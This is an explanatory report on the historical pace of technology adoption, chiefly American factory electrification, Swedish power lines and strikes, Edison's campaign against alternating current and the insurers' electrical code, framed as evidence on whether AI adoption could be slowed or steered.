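# Who set the pace of past technology transitions, and what that implies for slowing or steering AI

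## What it means to set the pace of a technology

In a technology transition, one way of doing a job replaces another across a whole economy. Factories went from steam power to electric motors, farms from horses to tractors, docks from loose cargo to shipping containers, and car plants from human welders to robots. Economists and historians have long studied such changes, mostly to learn why useful machines spread so slowly. The same history now also bears on whether anyone could slow AI, or steer it (change how, where or on what terms people use it), if safety called for it.

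History seems to support opposite views on whether anyone can control the pace of a technology. Electric power, farm machinery, shipping containers and industrial robots all eventually spread widely, which suggests that nobody can hold back a profitable machine. But owners, unions, regulators or governments appear to have changed the course of each one. Choosing between these views requires some defined terms, a little arithmetic, and a rule for deciding when an actor is responsible for the speed of a transition.

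### From invention to use

*Time for a Change* (Grubler 1997) follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in distinguishing invention, the first demonstration that something can work, from innovation, its first commercial use, and diffusion, its spread among potential users. Everyday speech doesn't separate these stages, which can be decades apart. Enrico Fermi's team achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in 1942. A commercial reactor began running at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, about fifteen years later, and by the 1990s more than a hundred reactors made about a fifth of American electricity. Most inventions never spread widely. American inventors patented over a thousand devices to catch sparks from wood-burning locomotives, but none solved the problem, which ended when diesel and electric engines replaced steam.

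AI goes through the same stages: training a model, deploying it (releasing it to users or running it on real tasks), and the slower process of hospitals, banks and factories coming to rely on it. An actor with great power over one stage may have very little over the next.

### The adoption curve

Diffusion is the cumulative result of many separate decisions, and the person or firm that makes each one is the adopter. Plot the share of adopters against time and the line usually looks like a stretched S: slow at first, then steep, then flat as the last few come in. Grubler finds the shape in American canals and also in the founding of Cistercian monasteries in the twelfth century. The usual equation for it is the logistic curve,

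$$y(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-b(t-t_m)}}$$

where *K* is the ceiling that use finally reaches, *t_m* is the year when use stands at half the ceiling, and *b* fixes the steepness. Since *b* means little to most readers, researchers convert it into the 10–90 lag, the number of years a technology takes to go from 10 percent to 90 percent of its possible use. The exponential term equals 9 at the first point and one ninth at the second, so the lag is the natural logarithm of 81 divided by *b*, or roughly 4.4/*b*. American canals had a ceiling of about 4,000 miles, a midpoint in 1835 and a lag of 31 years. Railways took 55 years. Cars replaced horses on American roads in 12.

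*Adoption of New Technology* (Hall and Khan, 2003) gives two leading explanations for why adoption follows an S-shaped curve. Adopters may differ in how much they gain, so that as the price falls, the few keen ones adopt first, then the large middle group, then the reluctant. Or they may be much alike but learn about the technology from one another. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the speed of adoption, because a tax works through the first mechanism and a demonstration project through the second. Both mechanisms can shape the same curve.

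The standard source on how long such changes normally take is Grubler's 1991 survey of 265 changes in the United States. The mean lag was 41 years, with a standard deviation of 42, but a few changes that took two or three centuries pull the mean up. The most common lags were between 15 and 30 years. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) cites the survey in its study of the mechanical cotton picker, which took about sixteen years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the American harvest. That is much faster than the mean but within the most common range.

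Their figures also show that a technology's lag can be longer for a whole country than for any of its regions. The picker's lag was sixteen years nationally, but eleven in the western states, fourteen in the Mississippi Delta states and nine in the Southeast. The national lag was longer because the Southeast started about nine years after the West. An actor can cause a late start without causing a slow spread, or the reverse.

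The survey should be read with caution because it counts the spread of literacy and the fall in infant mortality alongside machines, and because a smaller sample of 117 cases gave a mean of 57.5 years. In *Time for a Change*, a longer version of the same essay, Grubler (1995) warns that records include more of the short processes as they near the present, so an apparent speed-up over time may come partly from the record-keeping. The sample also cannot show how often opposition succeeded outright, because a technology that was stopped altogether has no curve to fit.

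Measuring adoption as a share of possible use is also difficult because possible use can grow. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* shows that early farm tractors spread fast within a narrow set of jobs, which widened as the machines improved. The total against which a historian measures 10 percent therefore grew as well. For a technology still spreading, such as AI in 2026, nobody knows what that total will be.

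### Replacing a machine that still works

Owners often delay adopting a new technology because switching would cost them more, though a long delay can look like resistance. In an example with invented numbers, a factory owner runs an old drive that costs 100 a year in fuel, labour and repairs. He paid for it long ago and could not sell it, so its purchase price does not affect his decision. A new drive would do the same work for 60 a year in running costs, plus 60 a year in capital cost. He keeps the old drive because the new one would cost 120 a year in total.

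His neighbour is building a new factory, so she must buy a drive of one kind or the other. The old kind would cost her 140 a year, 40 in capital and 100 to run, while the new kind would cost 120, so she buys the new one. Neither owner has made a mistake, and neither is more forward-looking than the other.

| Who decides, and what has changed (invented numbers) | Old drive, per year | New drive, per year | Choice |
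|---|---|---|---|
| Existing owner | 100 | 120 | Old |
| Builder starting afresh | 140 | 120 | New |
| Existing owner, with a subsidy of 25 for the new drive | 100 | 95 | New |
| Existing owner, after a wage rise that adds 25 to the old drive's cost | 125 | 120 | New |
| Builder starting afresh, with a tax of 25 on the new drive | 140 | 145 | Old |

The wage rise works because the old drive needs more workers than the new one. For simplicity, the example assumes that the rise adds nothing to the cost of the new drive. Any action that moves the gap by more than 20 changes at least one owner's decision, and a smaller one changes none. So a small measure can have a large effect on owners who are close to switching, while an expensive one can be wasted on owners who are far from it.

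Now suppose that old drives last forty years and that equal numbers wear out each year. An owner whose drive fails is in the neighbour's position and buys the new kind. Adoption takes 32 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent, even though nobody resists it. Grubler explains how quickly the car spread in much this way. Horses and cars both had working lives of about ten to twelve years, and the catalytic converter, a pollution control that spread as drivers replaced their cars, had the same twelve-year lag as the car.

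Existing equipment can delay a switch to better technology. British chemical makers in the late nineteenth century kept making soda by the antiquated Leblanc method long after the better Solvay process had arrived. Research that the economic historian Paul David cites in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* attributes this largely to existing plants that still covered their running costs. The long coexistence of horses and tractors on American farms, which Olmstead and Rhode discuss in *Reshaping the Landscape*, was partly a similar replacement problem. David also reports Edwin Mansfield's study of twelve new processes in coal, steel, brewing and railways. Nine took ten years or more to reach all the major firms, and five of those took more than twenty. David doubts that sluggish managers were the main reason for such lags.

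The example so far leaves out complementary investment, economists' term for the redesign, training and other equipment that a new technology needs before it pays. Cars needed roads. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019) argue in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* that such investments explain why breakthroughs since the Industrial Revolution have taken decades to show up in the growth of whole economies. If the factory owner must also spend 15 a year rearranging his building, the subsidy of 25 is no longer enough to make him switch, because he now compares 100 with 110.

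### Waiting for a better one

Hall and Khan point out that the adopter is choosing between buying now and buying later. The benefits of a new machine arrive year by year, but much of the cost, especially the cost of learning to use it, comes at the start and cannot be recovered. An adopter facing uncertainty therefore does better to wait until the benefits are well above the costs.

David adds that the promise of faster innovation can itself slow adoption. Suppose the factory owner with the subsidy would save 5 a year by buying today, but the maker announces that next year's model will cost 50 a year to run instead of 60. If he waits, he loses this year's saving of 5 and then gains 10 in every later year. If he buys today, it will make no sense to pay 85 to replace his drive with the better one, even with the subsidy. So he waits, and a year later he may hear about another model and wait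 again. The argument goes back to Nathan Rosenberg in 1976, and *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) found empirical support for it among firms that expected the best current technology to improve.

Government measures can backfire for similar reasons. David warns that if a state strengthens patents while spending public money to advertise a technology's benefits, suppliers may set higher initial prices, and two policies meant to help can together slow the technology's spread.

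Sunk costs also make it easier to speed up a technology permanently than to slow it down permanently. Hall and Khan note that adopters rarely abandon a new technology for the old one. If the factory owner receives the subsidy until he has paid off the new drive, he will keep the drive after the subsidy ends, because it then costs him 60 a year, against 100 for the old one. A tax on the new drive holds the builder back only while it is in force, and only until improvement cuts the new drive's cost by more than 5.

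### Who can act, and on what

The adopter decides whether to use a technology, but others can change whether adoption is worthwhile. An incumbent is a firm or owner whose income or assets depend on the older technology, like a canal company facing a railway. Incumbents can cut their own prices or press the state to burden the newcomer. Workers can strike, bargain over pay and staffing, or break machines. In 1830 English farm labourers attacked about 250 threshing machines, and Grubler shows that the attacks spread along an S-curve with a lag of thirteen days. States can tax, subsidise, license or forbid a technology, or buy and build it themselves. Developers, who design and sell the technology, set its price and decide who may have it. Insurers can refuse to cover a building or machine that fails to meet their rules, which for many owners has the same effect as a ban.

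Customers can also affect how quickly firms adopt a technology. Hall and Khan describe Susan Helper's 1995 study of American car-parts makers and computer-controlled machine tools. Among firms that stood to gain a lot in efficiency from the tools but had no stable customers, fewer than half bought them.

In this report, a lever is any action by someone other than the adopter that changes the speed or terms of adoption. Some small groups have disproportionate influence because they hold a chokepoint, a stage that few actors control and adopters cannot easily bypass.

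Controlling how fast a technology spreads is different from controlling the terms on which people adopt it or where they adopt it. Suppose a woman building a factory can choose between an old drive that costs 140 a year and a new one that costs 120, and a safety code requires a guard on every new drive that adds 10 a year. She still buys the new drive, so the code has changed the terms of adoption without slowing it, which is pure steering. If the guard costs 25 a year, she chooses the old drive, and the code slows adoption. If only one county requires the expensive guard, she builds in the next county and uses the new drive there. This is leakage, the movement of adoption to a place, firm or product that a restriction does not cover. Because of leakage, a county can have complete control over adoption within its borders and almost none over the national rate.

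Acting early to set the terms of a technology may have more effect than acting later. David draws on Brian Arthur's work on technologies that grow cheaper as more people use them, where a small early lead can grow until rivals are locked out. David's example is the typewriter keyboard, whose layout was permanently fixed by small accidents of history.

### Telling control from coincidence

An actor controlled the pace of a technology if adoption would have been faster or slower without its action. A strike didn't slow adoption if firms were replacing machines only as they wore out and would have adopted the new ones just as slowly without it. Similarly, fast adoption after a subsidy doesn't show that the subsidy controlled the pace if most buyers were building from scratch and would have chosen the new technology anyway.

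The test can miss a cause when several pressures act at once. Suppose the factory owner receives the subsidy of 25 and also faces the wage rise of 25. He would still buy if either were removed, so by a strict reading neither controlled his choice, though together they did. If the subsidy and wage rise were 15 each, neither would move him alone, but each would pass the test because he would not buy without it. Pressures that arrived together should therefore be tested jointly as well as singly. This will often be necessary. In *Lessons from the History of Technology Diffusion and Adoption*, a report for the British research funder UKRI, Nelles, Salihu and colleagues conclude from nine case studies that an adoption decision rarely comes down to a single consideration.

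Researchers can't rerun history without a particular strike or subsidy, so they look for substitutes. The cleanest is the natural experiment, in which an outside event exposes one group to an intervention but not a similar group, as when a law stops at a state border or a programme ends on a fixed date. If the two groups were following similar trends beforehand, the gap that opens afterwards measures the intervention's effect. The result is persuasive, but it applies only to that intervention in that place. Leakage can also distort it, because adopters who cross the border to escape a law enlarge the comparison group.

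Regressions across many countries or firms cover more cases but depend more on assumptions. The best example on incumbents is *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn 2005), which followed twenty technologies in 23 industrial economies over about two centuries. It had no direct measure of lobbying, so it used political traits that make it easier to buy protection: weak courts, lawmakers unchecked by other institutions, little democracy, and military rule. If lobbying matters, these traits should especially slow technologies that threaten a close predecessor, because only then does an incumbent have something to defend and a chance of defending it. Other handicaps, such as poverty or poor schooling, should slow technologies equally whether or not they threaten a close predecessor. The paper found the extra delay, and the journal version (Comin and Hobijn 2009) reports it again.

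This is good evidence that incumbents have slowed new technologies, provided that nothing else about those political systems made them especially hard on technologies with close rivals. It can't show whether incumbents can stop a technology permanently, because the model assumes that barriers only delay it.

Case histories can cover what regressions leave out. Comin and Hobijn themselves include two, on railways in nineteenth-century China and on telephones in Japan under the military government of 1932–45, to show that vested interests slowed diffusion and that it picked up once the politics changed. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, argue that economics is good at identifying causes but has been less successful at capturing social and political resistance or changes in the quality of work, which historians can follow through a technology's whole life.

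A case history's weakness is that it lacks a comparison. Nelles and colleagues judge that machine breaking slowed the spread of steam-powered factories without stopping it. That may well be right, but to measure how much it slowed them, we would need to know how fast steam would have spread through the same towns if workers had left the machines alone.

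## Factory electrification, 1880s to 1930

American factory owners began replacing steam engines with electric motors in the 1880s. The standard histories describe no machine breaking and no ban, yet motors took more than forty years to displace steam. The case suggests how slowly a profitable technology can spread when hardly anyone is fighting it, a comparison that histories of resistance usually lack.

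### One engine and a building full of belts

Devine (1983) reconstructed this history in *From Shafts to Wires* using engineering journals of the time. Until the late nineteenth century, a typical factory ran on a single steam engine or water wheel near its centre. The engine or wheel turned iron or steel rods called line shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion over pulleys to shorter countershafts, and more belts carried it down to the machines. A worker started a lathe by pulling a lever that shifted its belt from an idle pulley to a driving one.

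This arrangement also meant that machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work followed. The shafts turned from morning until night even if most of the machines stood idle, and just keeping them turning took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. When a line shaft broke, a whole room stopped. Fire could spread through the holes that carried belts between floors, so owners often enclosed the belts in costly towers. Workers spent part of each day filling oilers and adjusting belts.

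### From replacing the engine to removing the shafts

In the earliest method, electric line shaft drive, the factory owner replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept every shaft and belt. Motors first drove factory machinery in about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, but for the next two years they were mostly too small for heavy work. In 1885 Frank Sprague, who had worked for Edison, brought out larger ones. The Edison company promoted them because factories would buy power during the day, when few customers needed lighting.

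Printers and makers of cloth and clothing were early buyers of electric motors, which ran cleanly and at a steady speed. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement turned the shafts for 1,200 looms, using power from a dam upriver. Large factories without cheap water power had less reason to switch. By 1891 engineers had worked out that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small users but not for big ones. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, concludes that where steam was already established, motors could hardly win on energy costs and had to do something that steam couldn't easily do.

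Factories began using group drive in the 1890s, dividing their machines into groups and giving each group its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, probably the first large example, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. When a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, looked for an electrical system in 1893, two makers proposed large motors to turn ordinary line shafts. General Electric proposed seventeen smaller motors fixed to the ceiling, and the owners chose its bid although it cost the most. Its system was expected to leave less dirt on the cloth, and its alternating-current motors did not throw sparks into the lint-filled air.

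Owners who changed to group drive typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal, but this saved less than 1 percent of a product's total cost, because fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of it. Other gains mattered at least as much. One workshop could run at night while the shafts in the others stood still, and a breakdown stopped one department instead of the whole plant. Insurers, who also wrote rules for electric wiring, cut many manufacturers' fire premiums because power no longer had to pass through holes in the walls and floors.

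Unit drive gave every machine its own motor. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines because it often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, in which several machines share a motor, and usually cost somewhat more to install. The machines in a group seldom all work hard at once, so a shared motor needs only enough power for their average load plus a margin, while a motor serving one machine must handle that machine's peak load.

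Putting a motor on every machine let owners remove the shafts altogether. Under group drive, the building still had to support a shaft for each group of machines, and the machines had to line up beside it. Without shafts, builders could make roofs and walls lighter, and owners could spread a factory over one long storey with the machines in the order of the work. Owners could also run wires easily to a new wing, whereas extending a line shaft wasted power and made the machines run less steadily. With no belts overhead, travelling cranes could lift heavy parts anywhere in the building, and skylights could light it.

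F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that electric drive often raised a factory's output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Even a fraction of that gain would have justified the motors, whereas the fuel saving was under 1 percent. His figures came from manufacturers reporting their own results, so they probably describe better-than-average cases. But they fit what buyers said about their motives. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works told the same audience that he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the shafts.

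### How long it took, and why

In 1899 electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the power capacity that drove machinery in American factories. The share reached about 25 percent in 1909, just over half in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Paul David made this sequence well known in 1990 by comparing the slow payoffs from the dynamo, or electric generator, and the computer. A logistic curve through the 1899 and 1929 figures, with a ceiling of 100 percent, takes about thirty years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, which is at the slow end of the range that Grubler found most common. People now often base forecasts about AI on the delay, although David and Wright warned in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that nobody could infer even the computer's future path from it.

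These shares overstate how far factories had changed, because they include motors that turned old line shafts. Nobody collected national figures on which kind of drive factories used. Devine concludes that unit drive became the most common form only after the First World War, partly because engineers were still arguing about it long after 1900. In 1926 F. H. Penney of General Electric still considered it hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the conditions in a plant, though he thought individual motors predominated in new installations.

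David and his fellow economic historian Gavin Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to old factories and equipment that still worked. Because power was such a small part of total cost, cheaper power alone could seldom justify scrapping a sound steam engine, and the larger gains required a new building. Devine found that utilities had more success selling to firms that were building new factories than to firms that already generated their own electricity, few of which would write off working equipment early. One shoe factory in Maine kept its electric line shafts until 1962.

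Group drive probably added to the delay. An owner who had converted to it in 1900 would still have had a fairly modern plant in 1915, and he could not recover its cost. He would have had to judge unit drive against group drive rather than against steam.

Unit drive also needed different machines. In 1901 toolmakers still built most machine tools to be driven by a belt. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their products for individual motors, but the engineer F. B. Duncan complained that the tools needed a complete redesign, and a 1928 textbook still described such redesign as only a trend. Nor could anyone vary the speed of the cheap alternating-current motor without spoiling its performance, though that mattered less as manufacturers turned to specialised machines that did one job all day.

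Factories also needed people to plan the new layouts and teach workers to run them. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) argues that a change this broad requires new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and regulation, and that putting them all in place typically takes decades. This describes electrification well, but it doesn't show which of these requirements delayed the others.

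### Who set the price of power

Cheaper power could lead factory owners to switch to electricity before their engines wore out. David and Wright date the real momentum of electrification to the years after 1914–17, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially relative to other prices. Steam turbines had made large power stations much cheaper to build per unit of capacity, and by about 1917 they had overtaken steam engines in the utilities' plants. Better transmission let one station serve a wider area. Samuel Insull, president of Commonwealth Edison, merged small utilities and their markets to find enough demand for the big stations. Wartime inflation may also explain part of the fall, since a rate that stayed the same from 1915 to 1920 fell relative to other prices.

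Devine's figures give a rough estimate of the utilities' contribution. In 1909 about 16 percent of factory drive ran on electricity that factories generated themselves and about 9 percent on electricity they bought. By 1919 the figures were about 23 and 30 percent. Bought power therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the increase between 1909 and 1919, but little more than a third of the spread before 1909. These shares probably overstate the utilities' effect, because some of their customers would have generated their own electricity if rates had stayed high.

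Utilities made the clearest difference for small manufacturers. Many could not afford a power plant and had rented shaft power along with floor space in large buildings. Utilities offered them electricity for the first time. Most farms waited much longer for a line. Some utilities also paid for part of the equipment and work needed to use electricity. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free. Its head of sales, Sarah Sheridan, sent engineers to sell a complete system rather than just current.

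Governments influenced the price of electricity partly by changing who regulated utilities. According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), political changes largely freed utilities from control by town governments and put them under state regulation. Investors then financed holding companies that ran regional networks. A company that answered to one state regulator could presumably plan lines across many towns without bargaining with each of them. States plausibly removed an obstacle that towns had created, but the evidence is that investment followed the change in regulation. A stronger test, which David and Wright don't run, would compare states that took over regulation early with states that did so late.

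### The 1920s and dearer labour

American manufacturers got the full benefit of electricity only after the First World War. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to capital and labour combined, had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen major branches of industry, so David and Wright looked for causes that affected nearly all of them. They settled on the price of labour and electrification, which increasingly took the form of unit drive in new buildings during that decade of heavy investment.

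In the decade before 1914, more than a million immigrants a year arrived in the United States, mostly from Europe. The war blocked this immigration, and Congress then closed it off with laws in 1921 and 1924. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that these changes and the new factories reinforced each other. Materials moved faster and more reliably, which left workers with less idle time, and motors on individual machines gave them more room to specialise and use their own judgement.

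The rise in wages can help explain what factory owners did with electricity in the 1920s much more than it can explain the earlier spread of electric motors, which already supplied half of the power driving factory machinery by 1919. David and Wright show that American industries with more electrification also had larger gains in output per unit of capital. But wages rose in all of these industries at about the same time, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of higher wages.

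In Britain, expensive labour and electric motors were evidently not enough to produce a productivity surge on the American scale. Real labour costs in British manufacturing rose about as fast as in the United States between 1913 and 1924, roughly 4.5 percent a year, and British factories were electrifying too. Yet manufacturing productivity growth rose only from 0.6 percent a year before the war to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937. To explain the difference, David and Wright point to American employers' long experience with high wages and America's growing supply of high-school graduates who could learn new routines quickly. Meanwhile, British apprenticeship was declining, and no new form of technical schooling had replaced it.

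Better management may also account for some of the American surge. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) cites the business historian Alfred Chandler, who connected the surge with the rise of large firms run by salaried managers. In the early 1920s Henry Ford brought mines, shipping and rail freight under his company's control, and in five years cut the time needed to turn ore in the ground into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Motors inside the factory could have produced only part of that reduction.

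### What Swedish workers did

The American histories contain little about how workers responded to the motors. The evidence from Sweden is better because the country has detailed strike records and the state decided where some of the main power lines went. Sweden had no coal of its own, so the government set up the Royal Waterfall Board to build large hydroelectric plants. Fewer than 5 percent of parishes were connected to the grid in 1906, and more than 40 percent were by 1916.

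Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021), in *More Power to the People*, used this expansion to study how electricity affected labour conflict. Simply comparing parishes with and without power would mislead, because a busy industrial town might attract both power lines and strikes. But the Board had chosen the sites of its plants at Olidan and Älvkarleby mainly for their terrain and water, and had long planned to join them with a line, so the parishes in between got power early largely because of their location. Molinder and colleagues compared 192 of these parishes with the rest of Sweden's 2,470, before and after connection. Strikes had followed similar trends in both groups until the power arrived. An earlier version of the study, summarised by the three for VoxEU, covered 2,487 parishes and used distance from the hydroelectric plants, with similar results.

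One weakness is that Älvkarleby was chosen partly because it was close to Stockholm and could supply nearby towns, so its location wasn't purely a matter of geography. Molinder and colleagues got much the same result when they left out the parishes nearest the plants.

Connection to the line raised the number of strikes by about 11 percent and the number of strikers by about 42 percent. These percentages are approximate because most parishes had no strikes in most periods, so the calculation adds one to every count before taking logarithms. Strikes for higher pay rose by about 10 percent, and strikes against pay cuts or layoffs by about 3 percent. Among more than 5,600 strikes between 1891 and 1920, Molinder and colleagues could identify only two that looked like attempts to block new technology.

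The increase in strikes came in industry and services, where employers were hiring. On farms, where electric threshing and crushing threatened unskilled jobs, strikes did not rise significantly. Molinder and colleagues infer that electricity strengthened workers' bargaining position, since employers needed more workers and lost more from a stoppage once they had invested in costly machinery. Within industry and services, the difference between pay strikes and defensive strikes is suggestive but not statistically significant.

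Strikes against machines were rare, but that does not show that few workers objected to machines. Swedish farm labourers were the most likely to lose their jobs, and they were badly placed to strike because they had no lasting national union until 1918. Half of Swedish metal workers, by comparison, belonged to a union around 1900. The study measures how electricity affected strikes, not how strikes affected the adoption of electricity. If strikers won higher pay, they changed the terms on which firms used motors, but it is unknown whether they made firms install motors sooner or later.

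### Old plant or dear power

If working steam plant was the main obstacle in the United States, countries with less of it should have electrified faster, as Japan did. By 1930 its factories were more electrified than American ones. Many small Japanese weaving sheds moved straight from hand looms to power looms with electric motors, so they had no steam engine to scrap. Small match factories did something similar in the 1920s, when a Swedish trust was driving Japanese matches out of foreign markets and two large companies were trying to take over the home market. The small firms survived by installing German machines that a small motor could drive. Wengenroth notes that early enthusiasts for electric drive had hoped it would revive small workshops in this way.

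Britain is harder to explain in this way. It had a longer steam age than Japan or the United States, and many small local companies supplied its electricity. *The False Start*, a history of British electrification from 1880 to 1888, describes progress as awkward and hesitant compared with other countries. In 1926 Parliament established a Central Electricity Board, and most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. They still had plenty of old plant to replace, so the supply of power probably did much to speed them up, unless their engines wore out at the same time. Another explanation, from David and Wright, is that a latecomer can copy a finished technology and avoid the pioneer's mistakes. This would apply to Japan as well. Three countries are too few to separate these explanations.

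In the United States, factory owners probably set the pace until about 1910 by deciding when to build new factories, and utilities then sped it up. The evidence for the owners' role is stronger, because the engineers' testimony, the utilities' sales and the long survival of old shafts all support it. States had some influence through the rules that let power networks grow. In Sweden, the government's choice of route also determined which parishes got electricity early, and the evidence for this is unusually strong. But none of these accounts estimates how many years sooner American factories would have electrified if power had been as cheap in 1900 as in 1920, so ranking the owners ahead of the utilities remains a judgement.

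## Safety codes and rural power lines, 1881 to the 1950s

A factory owner who wanted electricity needed wiring that his fire insurer would accept and, unless he generated his own power, a line from someone else's station. Inventors, insurers, utilities and eventually the federal government fought over what counted as safe and where the lines ran, while the factory owner decided neither. Most farmers could not choose electricity, because no line came near them.

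### Edison's campaign against alternating current

In the 1880s Thomas Edison's companies sold direct current, which flows one way along a wire, at roughly the low voltage that lamps needed. George Westinghouse's company sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. A transformer can raise the voltage of alternating current for transmission and lower it again at the customer's building. At ten times the voltage, a wire delivers the same power with a tenth of the current, so it can contain a hundredth of the copper without losing more energy. Westinghouse could therefore serve a wide area from one station on cheap land, while Edison needed stations close to his customers.

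Westinghouse's first successful commercial station opened in Buffalo in November 1886. Two years later, Westinghouse said he had taken orders for 48,000 lights in one month, more than the 44,000 the Edison company reported selling in a year (Hughes 1958, *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current*).

A legal cap on voltage would have taken away this advantage, and its supporters could argue for it without mentioning Westinghouse. Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, began campaigning in June 1888 and urged New York City's Board of Electrical Control to limit alternating current to 300 volts. Edison let Brown experiment in the Edison laboratory and told an assistant, Arthur Kennelly, to help. At Columbia College that July, Brown shocked a caged dog with up to 1,000 volts of direct current, which it survived, and then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. When New York State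 adopted electrocution for executions, Brown obtained Westinghouse generators for the prisons and sent out a circular about the "executioner's current".

Brown denied that he was working for Edison. In August 1889 the *New York Sun* printed 45 letters from Brown's files. In one, from February 1889, Frank Seymour Hastings, secretary and treasurer of the Edison Electric Light Company, sent Brown a list of Missouri officials and suggested sending each a pamphlet. In March Brown asked Edison for a testimonial to help him add Scranton, Pennsylvania, to the cities that had "shut out" high-voltage alternating current, and Edison supplied it. Brown then asked Edison to approve $5,000 to buy Westinghouse equipment and test its efficiency in public. He expected this to help him shut off overhead alternating-current circuits through the Board of Health and to "head off investors". Hughes thinks the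 letters are genuine, partly because Brown offered a $500 reward for information to convict whoever had taken papers from his desk.

Alternating current was dangerous, but how dangerous was disputed. In October 1889 Brown sent Edison a count of deaths from electric lighting: 10 in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. He blamed alternating current for the increase, but deaths would probably have risen anyway as companies strung more wires. By 1890 he publicly attributed thirty deaths to alternating current. Westinghouse's agents, who also had a stake in the dispute, found only one that it might have caused. Elihu Thomson, an inventor whose firm Thomson-Houston competed with Edison and Westinghouse, had opposed alternating current as unsafe until he found a protective device for the transformer. His company began selling it in 1887.

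In October 1889 a lineman died in public view in the wires above a busy Manhattan street. Edison responded with *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889), which proposed limiting direct current to 600 or 700 volts and having inspectors enforce the limits, as they did for steam boilers. He wrote that he would prefer to ban alternating current entirely. He argued that high voltage served only to save money on copper and real estate. That was largely true, but the saving also made it affordable to supply customers far from a station. Westinghouse replied by proposing a safety rule that homes receive only current that a transformer had separated from the main lines. Edison's system could not have met it, because transformers do not work on steady direct current.

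Brown's side won little from legislators. Edison took part in hearings on a Virginia bill in February 1890, where opponents pointed out that only two of the fourteen Virginia cities and towns with electricity used his system. The bill failed. New York City did act after the lineman's death. Its workers cut down overhead lines, and many streets stayed dark that winter. Brown also mentioned cities that had shut out alternating current, which suggests he had some other local successes, but he was trying to impress Edison and did not name the cities.

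The incumbent then switched to alternating current. In 1892 Edison's company merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric. The company's own history, *Ghost in the Machine*, describes how the new firm used Thomson-Houston's expertise to bid for an alternating-current line from a hydroelectric plant at Folsom, California, to Sacramento. By 1917 alternating current made up more than 95 percent of the electricity generated in the United States.

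Edison's campaign against alternating current did not stop it, though nobody can say whether it delayed adoption by a year or two in some cities. His company controlled nothing its rivals needed, since they had their own patents and equipment, and many towns had already bought from them. Its investors could also make money from alternating current by merging with a firm that sold it, so they had less reason than Edison to keep fighting.

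### The insurers' code

Fire insurers, or underwriters, had more mixed interests. They paid for fire damage, but they also earned premiums on the new buildings that electricity encouraged people to put up. By 1881 one insurer had counted 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills, and underwriters soon began writing rules for wiring. *NEC History and Purpose*, from the electrical training company Mike Holt Enterprises, dates a national underwriters' code to March 1893. The electric light companies had their own rules, and by 1895 American electricians faced five conflicting codes.

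In March 1896 the rival groups met in New York to agree on one set of electrical rules. Minutes of the *National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules* list delegates from the insurers, the street railways and a telegraph company. F. B. Crocker, the Columbia professor who later reported the gains from electric drive, represented the electrical engineers. William Merrill, who attended for the fire underwriters, had set up a laboratory in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical equipment for insurers. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories.

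The delegates worried about being too strict. *125 and Counting*, a history in the trade magazine *Electrical Contractor*, quotes the minutes of the first meeting, where one speaker warned that costly standards would "stagnate the whole business", as he believed the Board of Trade's rules had done in London. He added that without new shops and wiring, nobody would have money to pay insurance premiums. The committee sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment before finishing the first National Electrical Code in 1897.

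According to the opening pages of the *National Electrical Code* (National Board of Fire Underwriters, 1897), the code was only a recommendation that the delegates had voted to make to their own associations. It had force because insurers could penalize owners who ignored it. Suppose the woman building a factory in the earlier example, who saves 20 a year by choosing the new drive, would pay 10 a year for approved wiring, while unapproved wiring would add 25 a year to her fire premium. She still buys the new drive, and the insurer gets her to follow the code without any law, because the extra premium would be more than her whole saving.

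Insurers made the choice easier by publishing lists of acceptable parts. In an 1899 supplement, the National Board of Fire Underwriters told wiremen in advance which fittings underwriters would approve and advised against using any others. This gave manufacturers a strong reason to get their products tested. It is harder to establish how often insurers refused cover or raised premiums over bad wiring, because rulebooks don't record this. Insurers did adjust premiums for electric power in other ways, for example by giving discounts to factories that got rid of their belt holes.

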